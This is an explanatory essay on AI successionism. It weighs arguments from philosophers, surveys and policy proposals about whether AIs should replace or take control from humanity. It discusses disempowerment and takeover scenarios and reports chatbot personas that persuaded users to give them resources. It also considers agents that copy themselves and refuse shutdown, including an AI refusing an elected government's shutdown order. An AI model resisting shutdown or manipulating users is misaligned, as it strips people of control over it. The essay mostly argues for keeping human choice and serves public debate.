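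The parable shows how easily a list can leave out what matters. Few people could write down everything they like about a forest, and doing the same for love or happiness would be harder still. An AI that maximised the qualities on the list might destroy the ones its designers forgot. A further conclusion of the parable is that people may have goals without needing a further reason for them, and may defend those goals even if someone "proves" that another outcome would be better.

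A reader objected that plastic plants make the successionist's case look worse than it is. He imagined a forest with trees as tall as redwoods and natural handholds for climbing. Some would bear peaches or walnuts, glowing mushrooms would light the paths at night, and bears would never attack anyone. People have already altered existing forests too, logging 96% of the old-growth redwood forests on America's west coast.

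The reader's forest sounds better than many real ones, so the parable can't show that improvement is impossible. But even he would not replace every forest with it, because he values variety. People who plant the new forest will still be there to enjoy it and to change it if they were wrong, whereas if AIs replace people, the people whose standards made the change look like an improvement will be gone.

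Sigal Samuel argues in Vox that value is always value to someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". If she is right, successionists can't argue that people should give up their place to make the universe better off, since nothing is better or worse for the universe.

If AIs were conscious, however, their future could be valuable to them, as ours is to us. To give humans priority, Samuel needs to add that people who exist have a claim that merely possible beings lack. This is plausible if failing to create someone harms nobody, but it would also mean that humans' priority would weaken once conscious AIs existed.

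### The charge of speciesism

Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015, but Musk now sounds closer to Page. In October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took him to mean that AI should replace humanity, although he didn't say in that sentence what should happen to the bootloader afterwards.

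People can want humanity to continue without giving other beings' interests less weight. A mother who refuses to exchange her son for a more talented boy can still believe that the other boy's pain matters as much as her son's. Similarly, someone can think that torturing a conscious AI would be as bad as torturing a person and still want there to be future generations of humans.

Williams comes closer to speciesism, because he thinks "it's a human being" is itself a reason for special treatment. Grau defends a moderate version, claiming only that being human is one of the things that can count morally. He finds the moral arguments for vegetarianism compelling and allows that some animals might have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

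Savulescu argues that a racist could say the same about being white. Williams had pointed out that racists usually defend their prejudice with claims about matters such as intelligence, which turn out to be rationalisations, while people who favour humans seldom offer any such defence. Savulescu replies that a racist could drop the rationalisations and simply prefer his own race. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, not how they might work in an imaginary world. But a racist who offered no rationalisations would still be wrong, so the lack of them can't be what makes a preference acceptable.

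Williams also observed that oppressed people eventually speak for themselves and demand equality, which animals will never do. This difference may not apply to AIs, because language models can already ask for better treatment, although nobody knows whether they are conscious.

A better reply to Savulescu is that loyalty to a group can be a good reason to preserve it without being any reason to dominate others. Most of us think that Welsh speakers may work to keep their language alive, but not that they may drive out their English-speaking neighbours. We also think it would be monstrous to sterilise Welsh speakers because someone else could make better use of Wales. People who want humanity to survive need to claim only that loyalty to humanity is a good reason to preserve it.

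A white nationalist may also say that he only wants to preserve his people, but the mixed marriages he blames for ending them produce children and grandchildren, and only a uniformity of ancestry disappears. If AIs replaced humanity, there would be no grandchildren. This reply assumes that having descendants is worth caring about and racial purity is not. That is easy to defend, but Williams's argument does not establish it, since he shows only that loyalty to a group *can* be a reason.

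### Could AIs prefer their own kind?

The reader who imagined the better forest also objected that if people may pursue their goals without proving them best, so may everyone else. The founders of AI companies could keep building whatever they liked, and the AIs could claim the whole universe for themselves. He thought this would amount to "might makes right" and end in succession anyway.

An AI that was a moral patient could be entitled to prefer its own kind, but that would not entitle it to act on the preference by any means. Parents may favour their own children, but they may not burn down a neighbour's house to give those children more land. The same restriction would forbid AIs and humans to kill each other.

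But a ban on violence may not be enough to preserve humanity. The reader pointed out that people could be gradually displaced without anyone violating their property rights, for example if AIs outbid them for land and electricity. Humans would then want laws that reserved some of both for them, while AIs might want the opposite. Loyalty could not settle the dispute because each side would be loyal to itself. For now, humans don't fully face this problem because they can still decide which AIs to create.

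### What has to survive?

All these arguments depend on knowing what it would mean for humanity to survive. Frick raises that question at the end of his paper and leaves it open, as Elizabeth Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’*. She doubts that most people, when pressed, would say humanity is just all the humans now living. They seem to think of it as more like a company, which can continue while its members change.

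There are several things that might have to continue, and they can come apart:

| | *Homo sapiens* survives | People alive today survive | Human culture survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two more centuries of ordinary history | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone moves into a computer and has no children | No | Only if an upload is the same person | Yes |
| Genetic engineering turns our descendants into a new species that keeps our languages and art | No | No | Yes |
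| A few thousand humans survive a disaster but lose all records and traditions | Yes | No | No |
| AIs trained on human writing outlive us | No | No | Partly |

Most people would say that humanity survives in the first case, even though everyone now alive dies. Many would say the same of the engineered descendants, so the species doesn't seem essential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves agrees that our descendants evolving into a new species would not in itself be cause for concern. But culture can't be the whole answer, because the survivors of the disaster would still be human.

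The hardest argument for opponents of succession to answer is that humanity could live on through AI after humans die out. At Faggella's symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he was content for humans to disappear because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. Toby Ord, who studies threats to humanity's survival, says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agent that we create. By that definition, humanity would survive even if AIs with moral agency killed every human being.

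In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks whether some AIs could be "some of us". The answer depends on what kind of thing a person is. Animalists say that each of us is a human organism, so an AI without a biological body can't be one of us. On the psychological approach, each of us is a mind, held together by things like memory, character and consciousness. People often find this plausible when they imagine a surgeon moving their brain into another body, because they expect to go with it. If the right kind of mind could run on a computer, an AI might be one of us.

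Sauchelli tests animalism and the psychological approach by imagining a damaged environment in which people can survive only by replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. An animalist has to call this extinction, even if the patients wake up with their memories intact. Many people who worry about human extinction would disagree. But some versions of the psychological approach oddly imply that if an accident wiped out everyone's memories, we would all cease to exist, even though our bodies were still alive.

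Sauchelli doubts that AIs can count as "us", because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness. Even if they could, calling them "us" would do little to justify replacing humans. If one country killed everybody else on Earth, humanity would survive on any definition, but that would not lessen the wrong done to the victims.

Panickssery offers a more useful test, because it depends on how one generation leads to the next. She accepts that humans may change greatly, as long as each generation comes from the one before, endorses the change, and is not replaced at any particular moment. She contrasts the evolution of apes into humans with a story in which chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. She might even accept a fast computer simulation of her family's descendants, provided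 it had no errors and every life in it was as real as ours, because she values each generation for its own sake and not only for what it leads to. By her test, enhanced humans could be humanity's continuation, while an AI that a company had trained from scratch would replace humanity as the llamas replaced the chimpanzees.

Small changes in values can still add up to a large one. If each generation kept 99% of its parents' values, about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) would remain after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Later approval of the result proves as little here as it did in Hanson's example of the ancient Greeks. Another reader told Panickssery that his younger self would have been horrified by the person he had become, although he was glad of the change. Her test doesn't prevent this drift, but it gives many generations a chance to object, whereas a sudden replacement leaves the decision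 to one generation.

Even people who reject succession disagree about uploading. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that many of them also want "posthumans" to take our species' place, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging with AI was probably our best hope. According to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he later signed up with a company to have his brain digitised when he dies. Truthdig says his best-case outcome is the extinction of our species, which is correct if everyone follows him. Altman could reply that he cares about people rather than their biology, and that the people would survive. But an animalist, who thinks that each of us is a biological organism, would believe she was about to die if she had to upload because everyone else was doing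 so.

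## The case for human choice

A woman who uploads her mind only because everyone else has done so can object that she had no real choice, even if uploading is perfectly safe. Her objection is about self-determination, which is different from survival. Humans could survive without it if AIs kept them in a reserve and made every important decision for them. Humanity could also end by free choice, if everyone alive decided not to have children.

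### Survival without a say

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions and reliably achieve them. A prisoner who decides to want whatever the guards have planned will get what she wants, but she controls nothing. People who followed Richard Sutton's advice to embrace a succession they couldn't prevent would be in much the same position.

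Chin and colleagues also summarise three kinds of disempowerment described by the researcher Bales. In domination, AI systems exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Disenfranchisement could happen even to people who are rich, comfortable and free to spend their days as they like.

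People can hand a task to a machine without losing control, because control exists at different levels. Someone who lets software do her accounts still decides what to spend her money on. A country could likewise let AIs run its trains and still control its future, as long as it could take the trains back.

### Two arguments for letting people decide

One argument for human choice is that people usually benefit from getting what they want. Most people want a say in their lives, and many want grandchildren, so a succession that denies them these things makes their lives worse. This argument doesn't depend on a theory about the value of humanity. But it treats preferences as something to add up, and the total could favour the AIs. Suppose 8 billion humans each have a preference of strength 10 for keeping the Earth, and 100 billion conscious AIs each have a preference of strength 1 for taking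 it. The humans' preferences add up to 80 billion and the AIs' to 100 billion.

The argument also gives no reason to object to an AI that correctly guessed what everybody wanted and provided it without asking. And some wishes concern events after a person's death. It is unclear how the birth of a great-grandchild long after I die could make my life go better.

The other argument is that nobody has the authority to impose an irreversible change on everyone. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult against his will wrongs him, even if the operation helps him and pleases his relatives. Jan Kulveit makes this argument briefly in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), calling it "basic legitimacy". He says that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that successionism denies them this. The main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, and neither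 makes it right.

One reader replied to Kulveit that this is too strong, because humanity could survive an AI succession. It could if AIs only took control, but the children would then live in a world where AIs made the decisions.

A bigger problem is that AI could replace humanity without force or deception. In Andrew Critch's slow scenario, every sale could be honest and voluntary, yet nobody would have agreed to the result. To cover this case, Kulveit would have to say that people are entitled to a real chance to stop the process, as well as to freedom from force and deception.

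Refusing succession also imposes a choice, at least on people who would welcome succession. The natural reply is that people could later reverse a refusal but not extinction. Another of Kulveit's readers disputed this, arguing that if humanity is likely to destroy itself with some other technology, stopping AI may leave nothing intelligent in the solar system, whereas a powerful AI would at least preserve itself. His argument depends on a pessimistic forecast for humanity without AI. Even if the forecast is right, it supports building an AI that could outlast us, which is different from giving it control while we are still here.

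### What people say about extinction

Surveys could check Kulveit's claim about what most humans want, though few have asked about it directly. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. They then asked larger samples to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst, and were then asked whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. Those who said the last two thought extinction was uniquely bad, far worse than the extra deaths alone would make it.

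Schubert and colleagues varied the question, which changed the answers a great deal:

| Version of the question | Britons who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% | 19% |
| People become unable to have children, instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants would have a very long, very happy future | 77% | 67% |

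The second version is closest to Derek Shiller's gentle route to extinction, although Shiller's last generation chooses to be childless. In the American sample, answers to it did not differ statistically significantly from answers to the plain version. In the fourth version, extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture for ever. AI successors might preserve much of both, so even these answers don't show what people would think of AI succession.

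In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues surveyed two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and 143 people in China. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, between 6.5% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither. Most participants pictured a catastrophe full of suffering, but on average they thought extinction would be bad even without suffering. One of the reasons they endorsed most strongly was the loss of all human progress, though a successionist would say AIs could carry that progress on.

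### What people say about AI

Recent American polls suggest that people care about control as well as survival. According to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, about 8 in 10 adults in an October 2026 poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll the same month, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

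People can want control over AI without wanting to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, in which most worried that AI models would harm people on their own initiative. But very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because respondents hoped for medical discoveries and wanted to stay ahead of China.

These polls cover risks and government priorities, but not whether people would accept AI successors that were happier or wiser than humans. When researchers ask about "replacement", they often mean jobs. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for instance, asked people whether they would prefer an AI to a human doctor or teacher. Someone could prefer an AI doctor and still oppose AI replacing humanity.

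Wording also matters in the AI polls. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a Yahoo/YouGov survey of 1,770 Americans from October 2025, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI "will destroy humanity". A year later, the share who saw a "high risk" of extinction was 20 points lower. Some opinions may have changed, but "somewhat likely" is also easier to agree to than "high risk". In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have given both answers, which are hard to reconcile.

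People's priorities also look different when they have to weigh them against one another. In one of the American samples, Coleman and colleagues found that 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. But the other American sample ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

A better survey of attitudes to succession would describe the same event in different ways. Researchers might ask half the participants whether wiser and happier AIs should inherit the Earth, and the other half whether their own grandchildren should be the last humans so that AIs could use the Earth. If the two groups' answers differed sharply, a majority in either group would not be good evidence of consent.

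### What AI researchers say

Critch could only estimate from conversations how many AI developers would be content with human extinction. Large surveys of researchers don't measure this, because they mostly collect forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports predictions from 2,778 researchers. Its question about the worst outcomes, described in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, combined human extinction with "permanent and severe disempowerment". The answers therefore don't show whether a researcher expects humans to die out or to survive disempowered, or whether the researcher would object to either outcome.

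Researchers' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, researchers asked to name a number of years collectively expected human-level AI in 29 years, while those asked for probabilities gave answers that implied 46 years.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a project that let researchers raise their own concerns and sorted thousands of their written answers by hand. It found that most worries were more immediate and social than extinction. But a researcher might leave out extinction because it seems unlikely, because other problems seem more urgent, or because they wouldn't regret it.

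### Whose consent?

Even if most people wanted AI successors, that might not be enough to justify replacing humanity. If 60% of 8 billion people voted for succession, they would overrule the other 3.2 billion. We accept majority decisions about taxes partly because a later majority can change them, but we would not accept a majority's decision to sterilise everyone else.

Requiring everyone's consent would prevent this, but it would also give each person a veto. If one person in a thousand refused, there would be 8 million refusals. The effect of the rule also depends on what happens when people fail to agree. If succession were already happening through automation, requiring unanimous consent to act could prevent people from stopping it.

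Each person could also decide for themselves. This works well for choices that mainly affect the chooser. The people who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good are free to have no children and leave their money to AI research. But if there is only one army, people can't each choose who commands it. Even private choices can affect other people, as when landowners who sell to AIs drive up the price of land for everyone else.

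Individual consent is therefore the right standard for having children or uploading one's mind, even if a few people refusing is enough to keep humanity going. Decisions about shared institutions have to be collective, and a majority may reasonably let AIs run services that a later majority could take back. Giving AIs permanent control is harder to justify, because those who object would have nowhere else to go. It should require far more than a bare majority, and perhaps a guarantee, which the AIs could not later withdraw, that dissenters could keep land and a government of their own.

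### Preferences that AIs have shaped

Suppose 70% of people oppose succession in 2030, AIs then spend ten years as their advisers and companions, and 70% favour it by 2040. Whether humanity has consented depends on how the AIs changed people's minds. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He says some ChatGPT 4o personas persuaded users to give them resources, depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights, without necessarily having made much progress in philosophy. He expects later systems to be better at manipulation.

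One of Kulveit's readers answered that more capable models could solve this problem if people engineered them correctly. Perhaps they could, but we would still have to tell a wiser AI from one that was merely more persuasive.

Outside influence alone is not a good reason to ignore a preference. Parents, teachers and films all shape what we want. A truck driver interviewed by AP mentioned *The Terminator* when he talked about losing control of AI. If influence alone made a preference worthless, we would have to dismiss his fear as well as a chatbot user's enthusiasm.

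A more useful test is whether the same method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. If a companion AI could just as easily have persuaded its user that AIs should always serve humans, her agreement shows only how skilful the companion is. A second test is whether she would keep her new opinion after learning how the AI changed her mind. Both tests need evidence that doesn't come from the AI, such as a comparison with people who heard the same arguments without a companion.

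### Would AIs get a vote?

If some AIs are moral patients, their preferences matter too. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 57% of AI experts agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare we should care about, and 21% disagreed. Those who agreed would not necessarily give AIs political power.

The public seems to separate these questions too. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* is part of a series that has asked Americans about AI and morality since 2021. In the series' 2023 results, 71% agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, but only 38% supported legal rights for them. Majorities also supported banning sentient AI (69%) and AI smarter than humans (63%). The exact figures are uncertain because results on some questions differed significantly between two survey companies that Sentience Institute used.

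Intelligence may not be what persuades people to give AIs moral consideration. In a survey reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Americans said that emotions contribute more than free will to deserving moral consideration, and that intelligence contributes less than either. A successionist who appeals to superior intelligence is therefore relying on a capacity that many people consider less important than emotions or free will.

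If each AI had a vote, a company could win a referendum against 8 billion humans by making 9 billion copies of a system that agreed with it. Even with one vote per model, developers could train in the preferences they wanted. Kulveit describes opposite pressures on what AIs say about themselves. Without moderation, personas that claim consciousness and form emotional bonds may spread because people protect them. Companies, meanwhile, want AIs that appear harmless and content to serve. These pressures give us as much reason to doubt an AI that says it is happy without power as one that asks for it.

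None of this would justify cruelty to AIs that were moral patients. They could have a claim not to suffer, and perhaps a right to independent representatives, without every copy getting a vote. But if people created AIs as fellow citizens and then permanently excluded them from decisions, those people would owe the AIs a better reason than that humans were here first.

### Why successionist ideas spread

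Kulveit explains why successionism could spread whether or not it is true, starting with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. An engineer may believe that AI could kill everyone, yet spend every day making it more powerful and want to think of himself as a good person. Other people feel sad about becoming obsolete or want to be on the winning side, and many have learned to associate new technology with better lives.

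Successionism can relieve all of these tensions, because it presents the engineer as a hero and the future as good. It can develop without anyone designing it for this purpose, because people combine existing ideas, such as that AIs are our children or that favouring humans is bigotry, and the comforting combinations are more likely to spread. Kulveit expects the pressure to be greatest among people close to AI development, but recognises that most of them may find other comforts, such as the belief that it is better if "the good guys" build AI first.

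One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' views psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about AI safety. Others in the discussion gave examples of what such an essay could include. One mentioned the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling that they have secret, important knowledge about AI risk. Another wondered whether near certainty of disaster is also comfortable, because further bad news hardly hurts and failure isn't one's own fault.

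Kulveit replied that he had similar worries about the spread of "doom" and accepted that more examples would have improved the essay. He still thinks successionism needs a special explanation, because it doesn't help people predict events or cooperate and because almost no philosophers endorse the versions he describes. But philosophers may overlook a good argument, and Shiller has published a serious defence of replacement. Another reader doubted that successionists feel the distress Kulveit describes, and thought that most of them assume progress is good and never consider the downsides.

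Researchers could test Kulveit's account by checking whether successionism is more common near AI companies. But a higher rate might only mean that people who already liked the idea were more likely to take jobs there. To tell the difference, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether their views changed after they joined.

People can assess an argument without knowing why anyone finds it attractive. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and claims about causes. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from failures. The paper makes no claims about motives,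 so its results neither confirm nor refute Kulveit's account, but they do show that much of the debate about existential risk concerns claims that evidence could help settle. The dispute over succession is different because some successionists would accept human extinction.

### People who come later

Kulveit also argues that people alive today have no right to make an extinction-level decision for all potential future humans, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. The appeal to potential humans is too broad. If everyone who could exist had a right to exist, every couple who stopped at two children would wrong the third child they could have had, and potential AIs could have the same right.

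An appeal to people who will actually be born is more convincing. If today's adults gave AIs permanent control in 2040, a child born in 2050 would live under rulers she had never accepted and could not remove. Every child is born under laws made by others, but most can hope to change them.

Our ancestors' wishes are a weaker reason to preserve humanity. Many of them wanted their descendants to keep their religion and obey their kings. If we may disregard those wishes, loyalty alone is not enough reason to honour their wish for human descendants.

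The same reasoning limits what opponents of succession may do. A permanent ban on sharing power with AIs would bind later generations who might know much more about machine minds than we do. Kulveit leaves open the possibility of a later handover. He thinks humans could become far wiser, individually and together, and that a handover chosen after reflection would be very different from one forced by competition. A reader of his essay thought this conceded too much, because most people wouldn't want their descendants to dwindle away however wise humanity became. That may be a good argument for survival, but anyone who defends human choice has to accept that later generations might choose differently.

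Another reader thought that waiting for a wiser humanity was unrealistic, because AI is improving so much faster than people are. If so, many generations no wiser than ours may have to make the decision. Letting each generation choose afresh, though it sounds fair, favors those who want to end human control, because they need to win only once. If each generation had a 5% chance of choosing an irreversible handover, the chance that humans would still be in control after twenty generations would be about 36%. If a handover required two generations in a row to agree, and each decided independently, that chance would rise to about 96%.

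## What each view implies for AI development and law

A rule that two generations must agree to a handover would achieve little if AI systems could already ignore it. Whether they could depends partly on laws about ordinary AI agents. For example, a legislature might have to decide whether an agent with no human owner may copy itself, hold property and refuse an order to shut down. Here, shutting down means stopping the agent but keeping its files so that people could restart it later.

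### AI agents without owners

The main views give different conditions for allowing this:

| | When to allow ownerless agents | Likely answer today |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness criterion | When it would spread fitter agents | Unclear |
| Fitness as a means | When it would help what you want to last | No, if you want human descendants to last |
| Successor's worth | When the agents would be good successors | No, because nobody can tell |
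| Human survival | When it would not endanger humanity | Perhaps some property, but little else |
| Human choice | When people agree and can change their minds | Perhaps some copying and property, but no right to refuse shutdown |

Under the fitness criterion, the legislature would need a further measure, because the law would help determine which agents are fitter, as the charge on copying did for types A and B. It might use the expected number of agents a century from now. Suppose permission would lead to 10 billion agents but carry a 50% risk of a war that destroyed them all, while a ban would certainly lead to 6 billion. Permission would then give an expected 5 billion agents, so the ban would be better by this measure. If the risk of war were 30%, permission would be better. Human deaths in the war would count only as lost agents, if at all.

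If fitness is only a means, the answer depends on what people want to preserve. Those who want human descendants have little reason to let ownerless agents compete with those descendants for land and energy. Robin Hanson regards AIs as our main descendants, but even he might not grant all three permissions. In *My Politics*, he worries that "overly aggressive and crude efforts" to align AIs or give them rights may block adaptive evolution. He doesn't specify which rights, but an obvious example would be a right to refuse shutdown, which would protect agents that had adapted badly.

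People who judge successors by their worth would assess each agent individually. A wise and conscious one might deserve all three permissions, while Paul Christiano's automated PepsiCo would deserve none. As long as nobody can reliably tell them apart, it makes sense to refuse both. Copying makes errors more serious, because a mistake about one agent could apply to a million copies. Agents that might be moral patients could still deserve some protection, such as a law against deleting their files after a shutdown.

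Valuing human survival and valuing human choice can lead to different rules about shutting down AI. If an AI protected a country from engineered diseases, someone who cared only about survival might want it to refuse any shutdown order it judged dangerous, even one from an elected government. A defender of human choice would object that voters could then no longer take back the power they had given the AI.

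A defender of human choice should care most about the power to shut AI agents down. A legislature could, for example, grant agents ten-year licences to own property and end the experiment if it went badly. But if the agents were entitled to refuse shutdown, the legislature might be unable to withdraw their other permissions.

Requiring every agent to have a human owner would not be enough, because one person could own 10 billion agents and the rest of humanity could still lose its influence. The legislature would also have to limit how many agents one person could control, or let a court shut them down against their owner's wishes.

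For now, people with very different values could vote to forbid ownerless agents from copying themselves or refusing shutdown. They might stop agreeing if researchers found a reliable test of a successor's worth. Some successionists would then want to free the agents that passed, while defenders of human choice would still ask whether the public had agreed to free them.

### Arguments against central control

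Guillaume Verdon distrusts any authority that tries to direct a complicated society from above. Writing as Beff Jezos, he argues that officials have incomplete information, which becomes less accurate as it passes up a hierarchy. He adds that they rely on models simple enough for people to understand, and that corruption at the top can damage everything below. He would let the market discover how to use a new technology, because he thinks too much regulation suppresses variety and slows progress.

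These are good reasons to distrust a ministry that wants to choose the best design for AI agents. They are weaker reasons to oppose a rule about ownership, because the government needs to know far less to write one. A town doesn't need to know which breeds make the best pets to require that every dog have an owner who pays for any bites. Under a similar rule for AI, thousands of companies could still try thousands of designs.

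Richard Sutton objects to a wider range of measures. In a 2025 talk reported by BetaKit, he described calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals or limit its computing power as calls for "centralized control". He compared them with controls on people, such as restrictions on speech, and attributed both to fear. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admitted humans often "suck" at cooperating.

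Cooperation between strangers usually depends on someone who can enforce agreements. Two companies with opposite aims can trade because a court can seize the assets of one that cheats. A court would have much less power over an AI agent that could copy itself abroad and refuse to stop. Sutton's own ideal of cooperation therefore gives people a reason to keep some central powers, including the power to shut agents down.

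His comparison with censorship also depends on who loses freedom. Limits on computing power restrict the people who want to use it, so governments need to justify those limits. But the limits wrong the AI itself only if it is a moral patient.

Hanson's proposals would make global rules harder to agree on. One of his ideas for stopping cultural drift is to split the world into many insular units that trade basic goods but talk and travel less. Verdon imagines something similar in a footnote, an "archipelago of network states" that have different systems of government and compete for members and money. Under either arrangement, one community could ban ownerless agents while another gave them citizenship.

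This would let people compare the results, but it might not protect those who chose the ban. As Bostrom warns, communities that restrain competition will lose ground to those that don't, and they may abandon their protections early because they foresee this. Hanson and Verdon might accept that result because they want communities to compete, but someone who had moved to a community because it banned ownerless agents would not.

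Hanson also proposes judging leaders by betting markets on how soon the world will reach an inspiring goal, such as a million people living in space. Leaders would then have a reason to permit ownerless agents whenever traders expected the agents to speed progress toward the goal, even if most residents objected. Hanson says he cares about liberty and democracy only for what they help achieve, so he could accept overriding those objections more easily than a defender of human choice could.

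### Bostrom's global coordination and its costs

Bostrom argues that if competition would otherwise eliminate what people value, only a worldwide authority could prevent this, by changing what competition rewards. He does not call for creating such an authority now. He thinks taxing agents that compete well would be more efficient than banning them, since they may do many jobs better than anyone else. He also suggests limiting their ownership rights and prohibiting the creation of agents with values hostile to humans.

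He even thinks unfeeling robots that owned property could be useful, if they increased total resources. Suppose agents who enjoy their lives own all of the world's 100 units of wealth. If robots then increased the total to 500 units and kept 60% of it, the agents who enjoy their lives would have 200 units, twice as much as before. They would be better off, provided the robots couldn't later take the rest.

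The main drawback of such an authority would be concentrated power, a danger Bostrom himself points out. Officials who decided which agents could multiply could favour those that supported them. In a world of separate countries, people can sometimes flee a bad government or get help from its rivals, but they could do neither under a single world authority.

A second drawback is that today's values could become permanent. If a world authority had decided in 1700 which ways of life competition should reward, it might have protected slavery and hereditary monarchy, because the people in power then accepted both. Bostrom says the authority could be small, leave people free to experiment and step in only when something threatened its constitution. That would make it less intrusive, but later generations might want to change the constitution. Letting them amend it would help, but agents that disliked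 its restrictions could then lobby for amendments too.

Another of Bostrom's ideas, the "safety pact", might reduce this problem. Before altering their own mind, a person would give someone they trust, perhaps a copy of themselves, the power to reverse the change if their old self would not have approved. Legislatures could similarly let an independent body cancel any new permission for AI agents within, say, five years, though this would work only if the agents could still be stopped.

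### Keeping the power to set goals

Chin and colleagues' account of control suggests what humanity should keep for itself. They say that being in control includes choosing goals and being able to change them later. Humanity as a whole does this without a central authority, because its goals emerge from culture, markets and the spread of ideas. AI successionism could lead people to give up this ability voluntarily. They mention Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion worshipping an AI god, as a more extreme example of such an idea.

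They think that if humanity uses AI to change its highest goals, it should do so gradually, with time to check that the new goals benefit people. They suggest that the slowness of the United Nations and of treaty negotiations may be an advantage. Their example is Christianity, which they say spread in third-century Rome partly because Christians cared for plague victims whom others abandoned, so people could see that its values helped them.

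The same example shows why a slow start isn't enough. Roman emperors later outlawed the old religions, and people who preferred them could no longer openly return to them. A gradual handover to AI could end the same way, with each step looking beneficial until people had lost the power to reverse it. Some successionists would reject the test that Chin and colleagues propose, because they would count benefits to AIs as well as to people.

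Within organisations, Chin and colleagues would let AI set routine goals that people can check, but would only let it advise on larger ones. A hospital might let an AI schedule surgery while people decide which patients the hospital exists to serve. They also recommend giving AI systems responsibility in small steps and keeping a way to do without them.

Their example is the payments company Klarna, which reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and drastically slowed its hiring. But service became much worse in unusual cases, so the company committed to hiring people again. It could do that because many people still knew how to do the job. If AIs had run a country's electricity grid for fifty years, its government might have the full legal right to shut them down but be unable to find anyone who could run the grid instead.

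Chin and colleagues also worry that power is concentrated among a few AI companies. They cite an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses by late 2025. They suggest obligations that grow with a company's importance, like those financial regulators impose on the largest banks. These would help address the problem of one owner with 10 billion agents, which a simple ownership rule does not solve.

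### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence (full text in Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

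The first condition protects human survival and control, and the second protects human choice, so the public could refuse a superintelligence even if scientists considered it perfectly safe. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes an introductory paragraph that lists further concerns, including the loss of freedom, civil liberties and dignity. The signatories do not ask whether a superintelligence would be fitter or more worthy than humans. They also do not rule out succession permanently, because a later public could approve it.

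The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description covers the first condition but leaves out the second, which would still apply after engineers had solved every safety problem.

The second condition is also vague, because the signatories don't say how much support is enough or whose support counts. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it approved, and added, "We did". But the poll released with the statement covered only the United States. A superintelligence would affect everyone, so approval by a majority of Americans would not show that humanity had agreed to it.

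### "Pacing the Frontier"

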